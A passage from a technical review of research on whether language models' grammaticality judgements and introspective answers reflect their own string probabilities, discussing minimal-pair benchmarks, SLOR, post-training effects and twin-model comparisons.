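The duck sentence has a plural noun between its singular subject and its verb. People often make agreement mistakes in such sentences, as in "The key to the cabinets are on the table". Futrell reports that GPT-2 gives "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" about 3.25 times the probability of "The key to the cabinets are rusty". This correctly favours the grammatical sentence, but by less than two bits, and swapping one noun for a rarer one could easily lower the probability by more than that. The figure may understate GPT-2's sensitivity to agreement, because the two sentences differ in the noun and "The key to" is a common opening, as in "the key to success".

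Wang and colleagues compare the ungrammatical sentence about the table with a longer, grammatical sentence that has a more unusual message. The longer sentence begins "The key to the cabinets was so thoroughly rusted" and says that the key would not fit into the keyhole. They argue that the ungrammatical sentence is almost certainly more probable. As support, they cite a GPT-2 measurement from a 2025 essay by Levy, Kim and Fox, in which one sentence is 146 trillion times as probable as the other. But as they print it, the figure favours the grammatical sentence, which contradicts their argument.

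The comparison is almost certainly printed backwards. Both sentences begin with "The key to the cabinets", so only the remaining words affect the ratio of their probabilities. A factor of 146 trillion is about 47 bits. For the long sentence to be that much more probable, "are on the table" and its full stop would need a surprisal of at least 47 bits, even if GPT-2 had predicted every remaining word of the long sentence with certainty, which is hardly credible for such ordinary words. If the short sentence is the more probable one, the long sentence has nine more words and 47 more bits of surprisal, or about five bits per extra word, which is unremarkable.

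Read that way, the figure shows an ungrammatical sentence with a higher probability than a grammatical one, though much of the gap comes from length. A model that accepted sentences above a probability cut-off between the two would accept the ungrammatical sentence and reject the grammatical one. A model that compared each sentence with its nearest variant would judge both correctly, provided it assigned "is on the table" a higher probability than "are on the table".

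### Well-formed nonsense

Chomsky used "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and its reversal to argue that probability could not explain grammaticality, since neither had any real chance of occurring. According to Sprouse et al., speakers remember the original after hearing it once or twice, but they read the reversed string with a flat, list-like intonation and struggle to remember it even after repetition.

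Sprouse et al. concede that the argument fails for these two strings, because a calculation from three-word sequences makes the reversed one about 38 times less probable. The original is now famous, so Futrell's new example is a better test. GPT-2 assigns "Flavorless sour thoughts dream angrily" a probability of about 2⁻⁹⁰ and the reversed string about 2⁻⁹³. Word order therefore accounts for only 3 of the more than 90 bits of improbability, and most of the rest comes from the unexpected combination of words. Comparing the two probabilities would favour the grammatical sentence, but almost any usable probability cut-off would reject it.

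Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which string probability separated plausible from implausible sentences quite well, often better than it separated grammatical from ungrammatical ones. A model that relied on it to judge grammaticality should therefore tend to call implausible but grammatical sentences ungrammatical. Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is a poor test of this because many linguistics textbooks say it is grammatical, and a model could have learned the answer from them.

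### Nested clauses

"The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" is grammatical. It means that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse, and the mouse died. Readers usually fail to follow it. Linguists traditionally attribute this to limited working memory, since people often work the sentence out when they have more time.

Hu and colleagues assume that errors are rare and about equally rare for every message, but they acknowledge in a footnote that messages expressed with nested clauses may be more likely to come out wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of the people who attempt a nested sentence leave out the same verb, and everyone else gets it right. The version with the missing verb then has probability 0.6 P(m), and the correct version has 0.4 P(m). Because the error is more probable than its correction, nested sentences are one of the few kinds that could distinguish the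 own-distribution account from the sentence-representation account.

Katzir's exchange with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, suggests that a model can give a correct verdict on a sentence without understanding it. He asked what the mouse and the cat did in "The mouse that the cat that the dog painted taught sang". Although he hadn't asked about grammaticality, GPT-3.5 responded that the sentence was grammatically correct but semantically nonsensical. It then failed to identify who did what, at one point suggesting that the cat painted a dog. When Katzir told it to think a bit longer, it repeated that the sentence made no sense. "Grammatical but meaningless" is also the standard description of Chomsky's sentence, so GPT-3.5 may have been repeating what such texts say, although one exchange can't establish that. According to Katzir, GPT-4 already seemed to handle nested clauses correctly in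 general.

### Illusions

"More people have been to Russia than I have" poses the opposite problem, because it sounds fine but has no coherent meaning. In the framework of Hu and colleagues, an ungrammatical string gets its probability from similar sentences that are correct. This one resembles several plausible sentences, including "People have been to Russia more than I have", so it should be fairly probable for a string that doesn't correctly express any message. This is a prediction from the framework, not a measurement.

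People may accept the sentence for a related reason, if they silently replace it with something the speaker could have meant. Clark, Levy and colleagues (2025) modelled this kind of repair, according to an abstract in MIT's *Publications*. They used a language model to estimate which sentences a speaker was likely to intend, added a separate model of the errors speakers make, and searched for the most likely intended sentence. With a fairly small language model, this combination reproduced established patterns in how people process sentences. So a language model's probabilities can be used to compare a sentence with its likely corrections, although here the researchers supplied the error model and the search.

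A model that had learned the published verdict would reject the Russia sentence, so a "Yes" would be mild evidence that the model had not learned it. Dentella, Murphy and colleagues (2023), among others, asked GPT-3 about grammaticality, but what such answers show depends heavily on how researchers ask and score the question.

### Correcting for length and rare words

Since much of the trouble comes from long sentences and rare words, researchers have tried to subtract their effects. The simplest correction divides the log probability by the number of tokens N, giving the mean log probability. The syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, also takes account of how common each word is:

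SLOR(s) = (1/N) [log P(s) − Σ log P(w)],

where P(w) is the frequency of each word w regardless of context. Pauls and Klein proposed it in 2012, and Lau, Clark and Lappin later examined it as a link between probability and acceptability. The score measures how much the context helps to predict each word, on average. A rare word costs little if it is no more surprising in the sentence than it would be anywhere else.

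Here is an example with invented figures, in bits, counting each word as one token.

| Sentence | log P(s) | Sum of log word frequencies | Mean log probability | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He went to the store | −20 | −41 | −4.0 | 4.2 |
| Cordelia went to the store | −34 | −55 | −6.8 | 4.2 |
| He go to the store (ungrammatical) | −27 | −40 | −5.4 | 2.6 |

The ungrammatical sentence has a raw probability between those of the two grammatical sentences, so no cut-off can separate it from both. Dividing by length doesn't change the order, because all three sentences have five words. SLOR gives the two grammatical sentences the same score and the ungrammatical one a much lower score.

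Hu and colleagues explain why subtraction should help in general. Write X for the model's log probability and Y for the quantity subtracted, with standard deviations σ_X and σ_Y and correlation ρ. The variance of the difference is

σ²_{X−Y} = σ²_X + σ²_Y − 2ρσ_Xσ_Y,

which is smaller than σ²_X whenever σ_Y < 2ρσ_X. Long sentences with rare words score low on both X and Y, so the correlation is likely to be high. Removing the shared variation brings the messages closer together, and the cost of an error then stands out more.

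In practice, the corrections helped only modestly. Hu and colleagues compared raw log probability with four corrected scores, estimating word frequencies from a large sample of web text because they had no access to the models' training data. Mean log probability and SLOR separated the sentences best, but their AUC was still no higher than 0.75. Neither correction removes the effect of how plausible the message is, since a sentence made of common words can still describe something nobody would expect. A frequency correction would also give misleading results on a test set whose grammatical sentences used common words and whose ungrammatical ones used rare words. In 2025, Tjuatja and colleagues re-examined how much length and frequency matter, and Hu and colleagues cite them among those who think the link between probability and grammaticality is a complex function.

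A network that answered from its own probabilities would need SLOR or a similar correction. The record of surprise that G. and Lindsey found in Llama-3.1-70B might provide one, because its effect depends on how surprising a token is relative to the model's expectations.

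## How far answers agree with probabilities

If a model's answers depend on how probable it finds a sentence, they should tend to be wrong on the same sentences as its probabilities. Checking this requires measuring both on the same sentences. In the comparisons of 2023 and 2024, the answers were mostly less accurate than the probabilities. In some of the newest models the answers are more accurate, which is harder to reconcile with the own-distribution account than the earlier result.

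### Asking models for their predictions

Hu and Levy ran four experiments on the three OpenAI models described earlier and on three versions of Google's Flan-T5, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters. The first experiment tested word prediction rather than grammar. They measured the probability of the last word in sentences such as "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large wings", once after the rest of the sentence alone and once with an added question asking which word was most likely to come next. They used 384 simple factual sentences and 222 items from news articles too recent to be in the models' training data. A model that did the task perfectly would have the same probabilities for the next word with or without the question, so this is about as close as a researcher can get to asking a model for its own probabilities.

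In the second experiment, the models were given 395 pairs like "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview", and had to choose the more likely ending. The other two experiments used 735 minimal pairs, 390 from BLiMP and 345 from SyntaxGym, another collection of syntax tests. In one, the models had to answer a yes/no question about each sentence. In the other, they were given both sentences and had to choose the better one.

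Each experiment used three kinds of prompt: a simple question, the same request phrased as an instruction to "a helpful writing assistant", and a more roundabout question that left more text between the sentence and the answer.

In nearly every comparison, the probabilities did at least as well as the answers. One of the few exceptions was the smallest Flan-T5, which gave the true last word a higher probability when the prompt was an instruction. Every model that did better than chance on grammar questions was more accurate when given both sentences together than when asked to judge them one at a time.

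For each pair of sentences, Hu and Levy also compared the difference in log probability between the good and the bad sentence with the matching difference in the model's answers. For yes/no prompts, the second difference was the log probability of "Yes" after the good sentence minus that after the bad one. The two differences correlated strongly for some combinations of task and prompt. The correlation generally weakened as the task moved from predicting words to comparing sentences, and as the prompt became less like a direct measurement of probability.

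So even when the question was about the next word, the model's answer did not simply reproduce its prediction. This counts against treating a model's answer as a readout of its probabilities. It counts less against the own-distribution account, which only requires that the answer depend on those probabilities, perhaps through several unreliable steps.

Part of the gap for yes/no questions also comes from the scoring. Hu and Levy counted an answer as correct if "Yes" was more probable than "No" after a good sentence, or less probable after a bad one. A model that always favoured "Yes" would therefore score 50%, even if it favoured "Yes" more strongly after every good sentence than after its bad counterpart. Direct measurement avoids this problem because it only compares the two sentences. Forced-choice questions avoid it too, but their answers were still generally less accurate than direct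 measurement.

A small follow-up in Mandarin Chinese found the opposite. On minimal pairs, one GPT-3.5 model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 60% of the time, but its forced-choice answers were right about 80% of the time. Hu and Levy suggest that a model built mainly for English may handle a Chinese sentence poorly when no other Chinese text comes before it. If so, the probabilities of isolated sentences can underestimate what a model has learned.

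Hu and Levy propose treating string probabilities as a model's competence, meaning its underlying knowledge, and its answers as performance, meaning how it uses that knowledge on a given occasion. Katzir rejects the distinction for language models. He argues that people can correct a mistake when they have more time, but more time does not help a model, so its failures are failures of competence. Hu and Levy respond that a model can contain the relevant information and still fail to use it when answering a question, and point out that examples in the prompt or written reasoning sometimes correct the failure.

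### The extra demands of answering

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, borrowed an explanation for the gap from developmental psychology. Young children often fail tests of abilities they have, because the tests also require them to understand a question, remember several things or hold back a response. Psychologists call these extra requirements task demands. For example, infants of six to nine months look towards an object when they hear its name, long before they can say the name.

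To answer a forced-choice question about grammar, a language model also has to interpret the question, keep track of which sentence is number 1, and put its answer in the requested form. If these extra demands cause the gap between its probabilities and its answers, the gap should shrink as models improve.

Hu and Frank tested this on 13 base models from five families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. For grammar, they used 650 pairs from BLiMP and a second set based on sentences from a study by Dentella and others. They measured the gap as a difference in log odds,

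log [a_d / (1 − a_d)] − log [a_p / (1 − a_p)],

where a_d is the accuracy of direct measurement and a_p the accuracy of the prompted answers. On this scale, differences near the ceiling count for more. The gap between 95% and 85% is 1.21, while the gap between 80% and 60% is only 0.98.

The gap shrank as models got larger, for both grammar and word prediction, but the evidence for grammar is weak. The statistical test only just reached the usual significance threshold (p = 0.046), and the gap hardly changed with size in two model families, Pythia and OLMo, whose answers stayed close to chance throughout.

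Hu and Frank also followed one OLMo model through its training on the word-prediction task. Its direct predictions became good early and then levelled off, while its answers to questions about the next word improved more steadily. They did not repeat this for grammar, because even the fully trained model answered grammar questions poorly.

The explanation gives a good reason not to conclude from a small model's bad answers that it has learned no grammar, but it is less informative about where good answers come from. A larger model might be better at using its own probabilities, as the own-distribution account holds. It might also have learned more from the grammar exercises and usage guides in its training text, in which case the gap would shrink because answers based on that material had become nearly as accurate as the probabilities. Hu and Frank acknowledge that their notion of a task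 demand is informal, and their results do not separate these two possibilities.

### A hundred and one languages

*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) reports the largest recent comparison. It uses MultiBLiMP, a collection of 121,305 minimal pairs in 101 languages. A program built the pairs from grammatically annotated text by changing one inflection in each sentence so that a verb or participle no longer agreed with its subject. The collection therefore covers only agreement.

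Chen and Jumelet tested six families of open models. Each model came in a base version and a post-trained version, which had gone through all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. They switched off written reasoning where a model offered it. The prompt asked which of two sentences was grammatically correct in the given language and allowed only "1" or "2" as an answer. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model in each family as a percentage, with all languages weighted equally.

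| Model | Base, direct | Base, asked | Post-trained, direct | Post-trained, asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.2 | 73.2 | 79.5 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.6 | 84.4 | 76.1 | 82.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.9 | 54.5 | 79.2 | 57.3 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 80.4 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 68.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 83.5 | 81.9 | 82.4 | 80.5 |
| TinyAya 3.35B | 76.7 | 55.0 | 74.6 | 54.8 |
| Average | 81.9 | 70.1 | 78.3 | 69.6 |

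On average, the probabilities are more accurate than the answers, by about 12 points in base models and 9 in post-trained ones, but the gap varies widely between models. Llama 3's answers are only slightly better than chance, although its probabilities are about as accurate as Qwen 3's. In Qwen 3.5 the two measures are within two points of each other, and in post-trained Gemma 4 the answers are six points more accurate than the probabilities.

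The figures look low because 36 of the languages have little or no text on the web, and some, such as Hittite and Gothic, are extinct. In this group, even the base models' probabilities favour the right sentence in only 62% to 69% of pairs. That is so close to chance that the answers cannot do much worse, so these languages are of little use for measuring the gap between probabilities and answers.

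The results are more informative for the seven languages with the most text, which include English, Russian and Spanish. In these languages, the gap fell from 23 points at 1 billion parameters to 4 points at 27 billion in the post-trained Gemma 3 models, and from 47 points to 7 in the base versions. Hu and Frank predicted this pattern, which is much clearer here than in their own data on grammar.

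The design probably makes some answers look worse than they are, because each pair appears in only one order. The good sentence comes first or second depending on whether its length in characters is odd or even, so a model that leans strongly enough towards "1" scores about 50%, even if averaging over both orders would show that it distinguishes the sentences. This may explain some of the near-chance results, including Llama 3's.

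### What post-training does to each measure

Post-training lowered the accuracy of the probabilities in all six of these models, by between 1.0 points (Qwen 3.5) and 9.5 points (Gemma 4). It had a smaller effect on the accuracy of the answers, which rose in some models and fell in others. Among smaller models, the two accuracies sometimes moved in opposite directions. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 4, the accuracy of the probabilities fell from 81% to 72% while that of the answers rose from 50% to 63%. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3, the accuracy of the probabilities rose from 72% to 78% while that of the answers fell from 70% to 51%.

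Post-training can, unsurprisingly, improve the answers, but the collapse in Qwen 3 is harder to explain. It also occurred in the best-resourced languages, where the gap between the two measures reached 43 points, so it probably has more to do with the answer format than with grammar.

Gemma 4 31B gives the sharpest contrast. In the seven best-resourced languages, post-training lowered its direct accuracy, which is based on its probabilities, from 98.9% to 91.8%. The accuracy of its answers, calculated by subtracting the gaps that Chen and Jumelet report, barely changed, from 98.5% to 98.4%. Post-trained Gemma 4 therefore scores higher when asked than on direct accuracy because its probabilities got worse, not because post-training taught it to judge grammar.

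Chen and Jumelet also traced individual pairs in this model across all the languages. The model gave the right sentence a higher probability both before and after post-training in 78.2% of pairs, only before in 14.5%, only after in 2.9%, and at neither stage in 4.5%. The base model's preference was generally weaker in the pairs that were right only before post-training, with a median difference of 5.0 in log probability, compared with 8.0 in the pairs that stayed right.

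The English losses are odd because 37 of the 43 pairs that Gemma 4 lost have no misleading noun between the subject and the verb, unlike the sentence about the key to the cabinets. For example, the base model preferred "Many details remain to be worked out, but we will keep you advised", and the post-trained model preferred the version with "remains".

Chen and Jumelet conclude that post-training damages grammatical competence, but their design does not establish this because they varied both the training and the format. They tested base models on plain text and post-trained models in the chat format, because people normally use each kind that way. A single sentence from a corpus is unusual in a chat, and G. and Lindsey found in Llama that chat formatting also changes a model's predictions. Some of the measured decline may therefore come from the chat setting rather than the training.

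Hu and colleagues' framework gives another reason for doubt. Training on polished replies should make errors rarer, which under this framework widens the gap in probability between the two sentences of a minimal pair. Gemma 4 instead got more pairs wrong. A plausible explanation is that its probabilities for text it would hardly ever produce have become a poor guide to grammar, though it still distinguishes "remain" from "remains" when asked.

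Chen and Jumelet found that the accuracy of the direct measurement depends on the text before the sentence. Adding a short statement such as "The following is a sentence in German", in either English or the language being tested, raised average accuracy by about two points in both base and post-trained models. In post-trained Gemma 4 31B, the English version raised accuracy from 76.1% to 79.8%, more than half the way to the 82.3% the model reaches when asked. In the 8-billion-parameter base Qwen 3, the version in the tested language raised it from 72% to 82%.

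A model's accuracy on direct questions can therefore vary. Even if its answers are better than the probabilities it gives sentences on their own, they may still depend on the probabilities it computes while reading the prompt. The name of the language and the surrounding text can help those probabilities in some of the same ways they help the answers.

### Emphasis

Pasternak found a larger advantage for answers in judgements about where to place emphasis. After the question "Who did Phil give a book to?", the reply "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is better than "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator", but only because of the context, since both sentences are grammatical. The experiment therefore tests acceptability in context, and it is relevant to grammaticality only if models judge the two in similar ways.

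Pasternak wrote 282 pairs of six kinds: replies to questions, sentences with "only", sentences with "too", sentences with adverbs such as "usually", and two kinds of contrast, as in "Sarah didn't buy the GREEN shirt". He marked the emphasis in eight common ways, including capitals, underlining, bold and italics, which gave 2,256 pairs. He then tested each of his 17 instruction-tuned models with string probabilities and with two wordings each of a forced-choice prompt and a yes/no prompt.

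A model could get some of these pairs right without using the context, just by knowing that speakers stress nouns more often than words like "the". Pasternak therefore reran every pair without its context. The larger models still did slightly better than chance, so the material has some bias of this sort, but they did much better with the context.

String probabilities favoured the right sentence more often than chance in all 17 models. In the smaller models they were also more accurate than the models' answers, as in the earlier studies. Forced-choice answers generally improved with model size, and in some of the larger models they were more accurate than string probabilities. Gemma 4 31B scored 95.3% with one wording and 91.7% with the other, and Qwen3.5 27B scored 91.3% with its better wording. These were the three highest scores in the experiment by any method. Forced choice significantly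 outperformed string probability in five of the 34 combinations of model and wording, and the difference was large in the four that involved Gemma 4.

Pasternak's explanation is that these models rarely produce emphasis marks unless something in the conversation calls for them. None of his contexts contained any, so both sentences in a pair were unlikely replies, whichever word carried the emphasis. This could distort a comparison of probabilities, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that emphasizing the right word makes a sentence 3 bits more probable, but that, for reasons unrelated to meaning, the marks make it 46 bits less probable before the right word and only 40 before the wrong one. The wrong sentence is then 3 bits more probable overall. In a forced choice, the marks are already in the model's input, and having the sentences side by side makes it clear that only the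 emphasis differs.

If this is correct, less familiar marks should reduce the accuracy of the probabilities more than that of the answers. Pasternak's second experiment used ten of the random symbol strings described earlier and 2,820 pairs. Accuracy generally fell, but string probability still beat chance in every model, so what the models had learned about emphasis did not depend on familiar formatting. Forced-choice answers lost less accuracy than string probabilities in nearly every model, and were now significantly more accurate in 12 of the 34 combinations, up from five. String probabilities often started with higher accuracy and so had more to lose, but a statistical analysis that adjusted for starting accuracy gave the same result.

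### Can an answer be better than its source?

These results count against the simplest version of the own-distribution account, in which a model compares the output probabilities of the two sentences and names the more probable one. Suppose the right sentence is more probable in 80 of 100 pairs. A model that always names the more probable sentence gets 80 right. If it misreports one comparison in ten, regardless of which sentence is right, it keeps 72 of the 80 and gains two of the other 20, for a total of 74. To reach 95, it would need information beyond the comparison to identify pairs in which the less probable sentence is right.

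But the model also computes probabilities that Pasternak did not measure. He measured the probability of each sentence as the assistant's reply. In the forced-choice prompt, the sentences are part of the user's message, after instructions that announce them, and the second follows a near-copy of itself with the same kind of marks. The marks may be much less surprising there. A model could also correct for the improbability of the marks, much as SLOR corrects for rare words, and respond only to the remaining surprise. Its answers would then depend on its own probabilities and still be more accurate than the string probabilities in the experiment.

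A researcher could check this fairly directly by measuring the probabilities of both sentences where they appear in the forced-choice prompt, in both orders, with and without the tokens that make up the marks. If none of these measurements came close to 95% accuracy, the own-distribution account would be very hard to defend for this model. Pasternak does not report such measurements.

The experiments do not rule out the earlier-requests account either. Linguistics texts discuss the effect of emphasis on "only" at length, so a model that worked out what the symbols were for could apply a rule it had read, even though no training text could have taught it to judge sentences with these particular random symbols. Such a rule would not as easily explain why the string probability results also held when the symbols changed, because measuring string probability does not involve asking the model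 for a judgement. That suggests the model has at least some knowledge of emphasis that it uses in ordinary prediction, whether or not it also uses that knowledge in its answers.

### Production and comprehension

Pasternak's second interpretation of such differences is that string probability may be comparable to production in people, and prompting to comprehension. If so, neither is the one true measure of a model's knowledge of language. He calls these terms anthropomorphising.

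The comparison fits his main result, because people can understand an accent or a notation that they would never use themselves. It also fits Chen and Jumelet's results for Gemma 4, whose answers stayed accurate on sentences that the model had become worse at scoring.

The distinction between reading and writing fits a transformer less well, since it has no separate parts for the two. A transformer processes a token in the same way whether a user typed it or the model generated it, provided that the preceding tokens are identical, and it predicts the next token in both cases. The useful distinction is between what the network predicts before a word arrives and what its hidden states contain afterwards. String probability measures only the predictions, while an answer can draw on the hidden states, so in that sense a model could "comprehend" a sentence better than it predicts it.

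The yes/no results are hard to explain on this reading. A yes/no prompt also gives the model the sentence as input, so good comprehension should help. But yes/no answers were the weakest of the three measures in the first experiment, and with random symbols they stayed around chance. A general tendency to answer "Yes" cannot account for this, because Pasternak's scoring cancels it out. He thinks that seeing both sentences together may matter more than having them in the input, though he allows that his yes/no prompts may have been poor. A model shown only one sentence containing "$:#swam#:$" has no way to tell that it should ignore the symbols, so it may judge the sentence unacceptable wherever they appear.

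### What equal and unequal scores can show

Equal accuracy doesn't show that a model's answers come from its probabilities. Suppose each is right on 80 of 100 pairs. The two would agree on all 100 pairs if they failed on the same 20, on about 68 if their errors were unrelated, and on only 60 if they never failed on the same pair.

When a model's probabilities and answers are both almost always right, close agreement between them is weak evidence that the answers come from the probabilities. In the seven best-resourced languages, the base version of Gemma 4 31B is right 98.9% of the time by direct measurement of its probabilities and 98.5% of the time when asked. With scores this high, the two must agree on at least 97.4% of pairs on average, wherever the answers come from. After post-training, the scores are 91.8% and 98.4%, so the answers must go against the measured probabilities in at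 least 6.6% of pairs. The post-trained model therefore can't simply be reporting those probabilities, but it could still be using the probabilities it computes within the prompt.

Unequal scores do not rule out a common source either, particularly when the answers score lower than the probabilities. If a model's probabilities are right 95% of the time and its answers follow them in three cases out of four, the answers will be right 72.5% of the time. Every answer might still depend on the probabilities, and the additional errors might come from misreading the question or a bias towards answering "1". The poor answers of Llama 3 and TinyAya are therefore almost no evidence of where their answers come from.

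Hu and Levy compared the measures pair by pair, which is more informative than comparing only total scores, as Chen and Jumelet did for answers and probabilities. But the measures can also correlate across pairs because some errors are more obvious than others. "The cats annoys Tim" contains a mistake that usage guides explain and that ordinary text seldom contains. A model that applied a rule and a model that relied on its own probabilities would both reject it firmly, and both might be less decisive about a subtler pair. To tell these two kinds of model apart, researchers need to compare the model being tested with another that does well and badly on the same pairs, such as the twin in Song and colleagues' test.

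## Whether a model predicts its own probabilities better than a twin's

Two language models trained on similar text agree about most sentences, so model A's answers will match model B's probabilities fairly well, even though A has no access to them. So the main measure in Song and colleagues' study of 21 open models is how much better A's answers match A's own probabilities than they match B's.

The choice of B matters. Suppose A's training text contained very little legal English, and B was trained on more of it. A's probabilities for legal sentences would be poor, and so would its answers about them, while B would do well on both. A's answers would then match A's probabilities better than B's simply because of the gap in A's training. If B is a twin, it has the same gap, so the gap can't explain a better match.

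### One pair measured twice

Song and colleagues used 670 minimal pairs from BLiMP, ten from each of its 67 sets, and 378 pairs from articles in *Linguistic Inquiry* in which the two sentences differ by a single word. For a grammatical sentence S₁ and its ungrammatical partner S₂, a model's direct preference is

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

To get the prompted preference, they ask a forced-choice question twice, with S₁ listed first in prompt p₁ and second in prompt p₂:

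ΔMeta = ½ [(log P("1" | p₁) − log P("2" | p₁)) + (log P("2" | p₂) − log P("1" | p₂))].

In an example with invented numbers, a model gives "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" a natural log probability of −31.2 and the version with "is" −35.8, so ΔDirect is 4.6. Its log preference for the correct answer is 1.67 with the grammatical sentence first and 0.69 with the order reversed, so ΔMeta is the average, 1.18.

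The two figures for this pair, 4.6 and 1.18, are on different scales, so the useful comparison is how each measure varies from pair to pair. Suppose that on another pair A gives a slightly higher probability to the ungrammatical sentence, while its twin gives a higher probability to the grammatical one. If A's answers depend on A's probabilities, its answers about that pair should tend to be uncertain or wrong, which the twin's probabilities would not predict.

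The study uses eight prompts, of which five are forced choices and three present one sentence at a time. For those three, ΔMeta is the difference between the model's preference for the favourable answer after one sentence and its preference after the other. Some prompts ask about grammaticality or acceptability, and others ask which sentence the model would be more likely to produce. For every combination of models A and B, including A with itself, Song and colleagues correlated A's ΔMeta with B's ΔDirect across sentence pairs and averaged the correlations over the prompts.

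They also measured how similar A and B were in two ways. The first is a ranking by family history, in which a model is closest to itself, then to its seed variants, then to the base or instruction-tuned version of the same model, then to other members of its family, and finally to everything else. The second is the correlation between ΔDirect of A and ΔDirect of B, which involves no prompting.

There were three possible outcomes. If models misread the questions and answered at random, the match between one model's answers and another's probabilities would not depend on how similar the two models were. If answers reflected real information about grammar but no access to the model's own probabilities, the match would rise with similarity, with no further increase when a model was compared with itself. If models could introspect, their answers would match their own probabilities better than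 similarity alone would predict.

### No bonus for the same model

The 21 models ranged from 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters and came from the OLMo-2, Qwen-2.5, Llama-3 and Mistral families. Both methods were fairly accurate, but they agreed less than their accuracy might suggest. Song and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of pairs on which the two methods choose the same sentence and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. The result was around 0.25 across models and prompts. If each method chose the right sentence in 85% of pairs, they would agree on about 75% with unrelated errors, and a kappa of 0.25 raises that only to 81%.

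For the main analysis, they kept the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, because a pair that everyone gets right cannot distinguish one model from another. On these pairs, no correlation between answers and probabilities exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. (It was higher on the full set, at about 0.36 among the OLMo-2 models, since the easy pairs push everything in the same direction.)

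A model's answers did not match its own probabilities significantly better than they matched the probabilities of its seed variants, its base or instruction-tuned counterpart, or other models in its family. They matched the probabilities of unrelated models significantly worse, but only by 0.03.

Song and colleagues then used a regression to predict the match from the two models' measured similarity and their category. Similarity had a clear positive effect. If introspection gave each model an extra advantage with itself, the coefficients for the other categories should have been negative. Seed variants and base or instruction-tuned counterparts showed no significant difference, while models of the same family and unrelated models had positive coefficients of about 0.05. Among models with at least 70 billion parameters, those last two coefficients were slightly negative, as expected under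 introspection, but neither differed significantly from zero.

### Words with no right answer

Grammar may be hard to introspect about, so in the second experiment Song and colleagues asked about single words. Each item had an opening and two possible next words of similar frequency, and the model had to choose the better continuation or, in some prompts, the one it was more likely to produce. There were four sets of 1,000 items. The first came from Wikipedia and the second from news articles published in late October 2024, after the models' training data ended, as far as anyone knows. For the third, the researchers replaced every word of a news sentence with another of the same part of speech. The fourth used strings of random words, such as one ending "polished fatalism baryta" with the options "inadmissible" and "savours".

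The last two sets are the clever part of the design because their items have no right word. On ordinary text, every good model tends towards the right word, so any two will agree. Without that source of agreement, a model's own quirks can show more clearly. No worksheet or usage guide could have covered these items either.

The results were the same as for grammar. On all four sets, one model's answers matched another's probabilities more closely when the models were more similar, and models had no added advantage in predicting their own. On random words, the OLMo-2 models' answers correlated with the probabilities at about 0.18, so they weren't arbitrary, but the correlation may simply reflect word frequency. Although the random alternatives had been matched to the original words, their exact forms turned out to be more common, and the models' probabilities leaned slightly towards them.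 Any two models that favour common words would therefore agree to some extent.

### How much a twin could reveal

Song and colleagues acknowledge that they found a null result and that another setting, perhaps with larger closed models, might show introspection. Pasternak makes the same reservation. A null result is weaker evidence when the expected effect is small, and for twins the effect would have been tiny even if the own-distribution account were true.

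Suppose that A's answers depend on A's probabilities and otherwise only on random noise. The correlations then follow a simple rule:

r(ΔMeta_A, ΔDirect_B) = r(ΔMeta_A, ΔDirect_A) × r(ΔDirect_A, ΔDirect_B).

Suppose model A's answers correlate at 0.20 with its own probabilities, and its twin's probabilities correlate at 0.98 with A's. The 0.98 is a guess, but Song and colleagues found that the correlation between seed variants was not significantly below a model's perfect correlation with itself. A's answers should then correlate at 0.196 with the twin's probabilities, which is 0.004 lower than with A's own. With 294 sentence pairs, the sampling error of such a difference is about 0.012, so detecting it reliably with a single pair of twins would take roughly 20,000 sentence pairs. BLiMP has 67,000, but its sentences repeat each other's structure so much that they would count as fewer independent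 pairs.

The published figures for the OLMo-2 models are consistent with either an effect of this size or no effect. Across six sets of items, a model's match with itself minus its match with the other OLMo-2 models ranged from −0.011 to 0.008. Five of the six differences were positive, and none was significant.

The rule also limits what the regression can show. Under the rule, the match rises in a straight line with similarity, in proportion to it, and a model's match with itself lies on that line. Even a model that reported its own ΔDirect perfectly would show no bonus once the regression controlled for similarity, because its answers would match every other model exactly as well as its probabilities do. The missing bonus is therefore weak evidence against the own-distribution account.

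The positive coefficients are the better evidence. If A's answers depended only on A's probabilities and noise, the regression line would pass through zero, because a model whose probabilities were uncorrelated with A's could not predict A's answers. The published coefficients put a model's average match with itself at about 0.13. For an unrelated model whose probabilities correlate at 0.5 with A's, a line through zero would then give a match of about 0.07, but the regression gives 0.13. Unrelated models therefore predicted A's answers much better than they should have if A's probabilities were the only link.

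So much of the match must come from something the models share. Grammar is the obvious candidate, and the answers could reflect it because the training text contains rules and labelled examples or because the models internally mark sentences as ill-formed. A model could also still be answering from its own probabilities if it first corrects for rare words and unlikely messages, since what remains may be mostly the part it shares with other models.

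*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) proposes that researchers in this field report null results with an equivalence bound, a limit on how large the effect could still be, instead of a non-significant difference. Such a bound would make the grammar result easier to interpret. It might well rule out a self-advantage of 0.05 among the OLMo-2 models, but it would have to be far tighter to exclude 0.004.

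### The models and the target

Only OLMo-2 had twins, and these were all base models, with 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The strictest comparison therefore used some of the smaller models in the study, and the smaller models were the ones whose answers were less accurate than their probabilities. If a model answers the question poorly, its answers reveal little about what it has access to.

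It is also not quite clear how these twins differ. Song and colleagues call them different random initialisations in the main text, but in an appendix they describe copies trained on the same data in a different order, alongside final models with averaged weights. Averaging the weights of networks with unrelated starting points usually produces a model that performs badly, so the copies probably branched off from a common model partway through training. If so, the twins are unusually similar, which makes the comparison cleaner but the effect it could detect even smaller.

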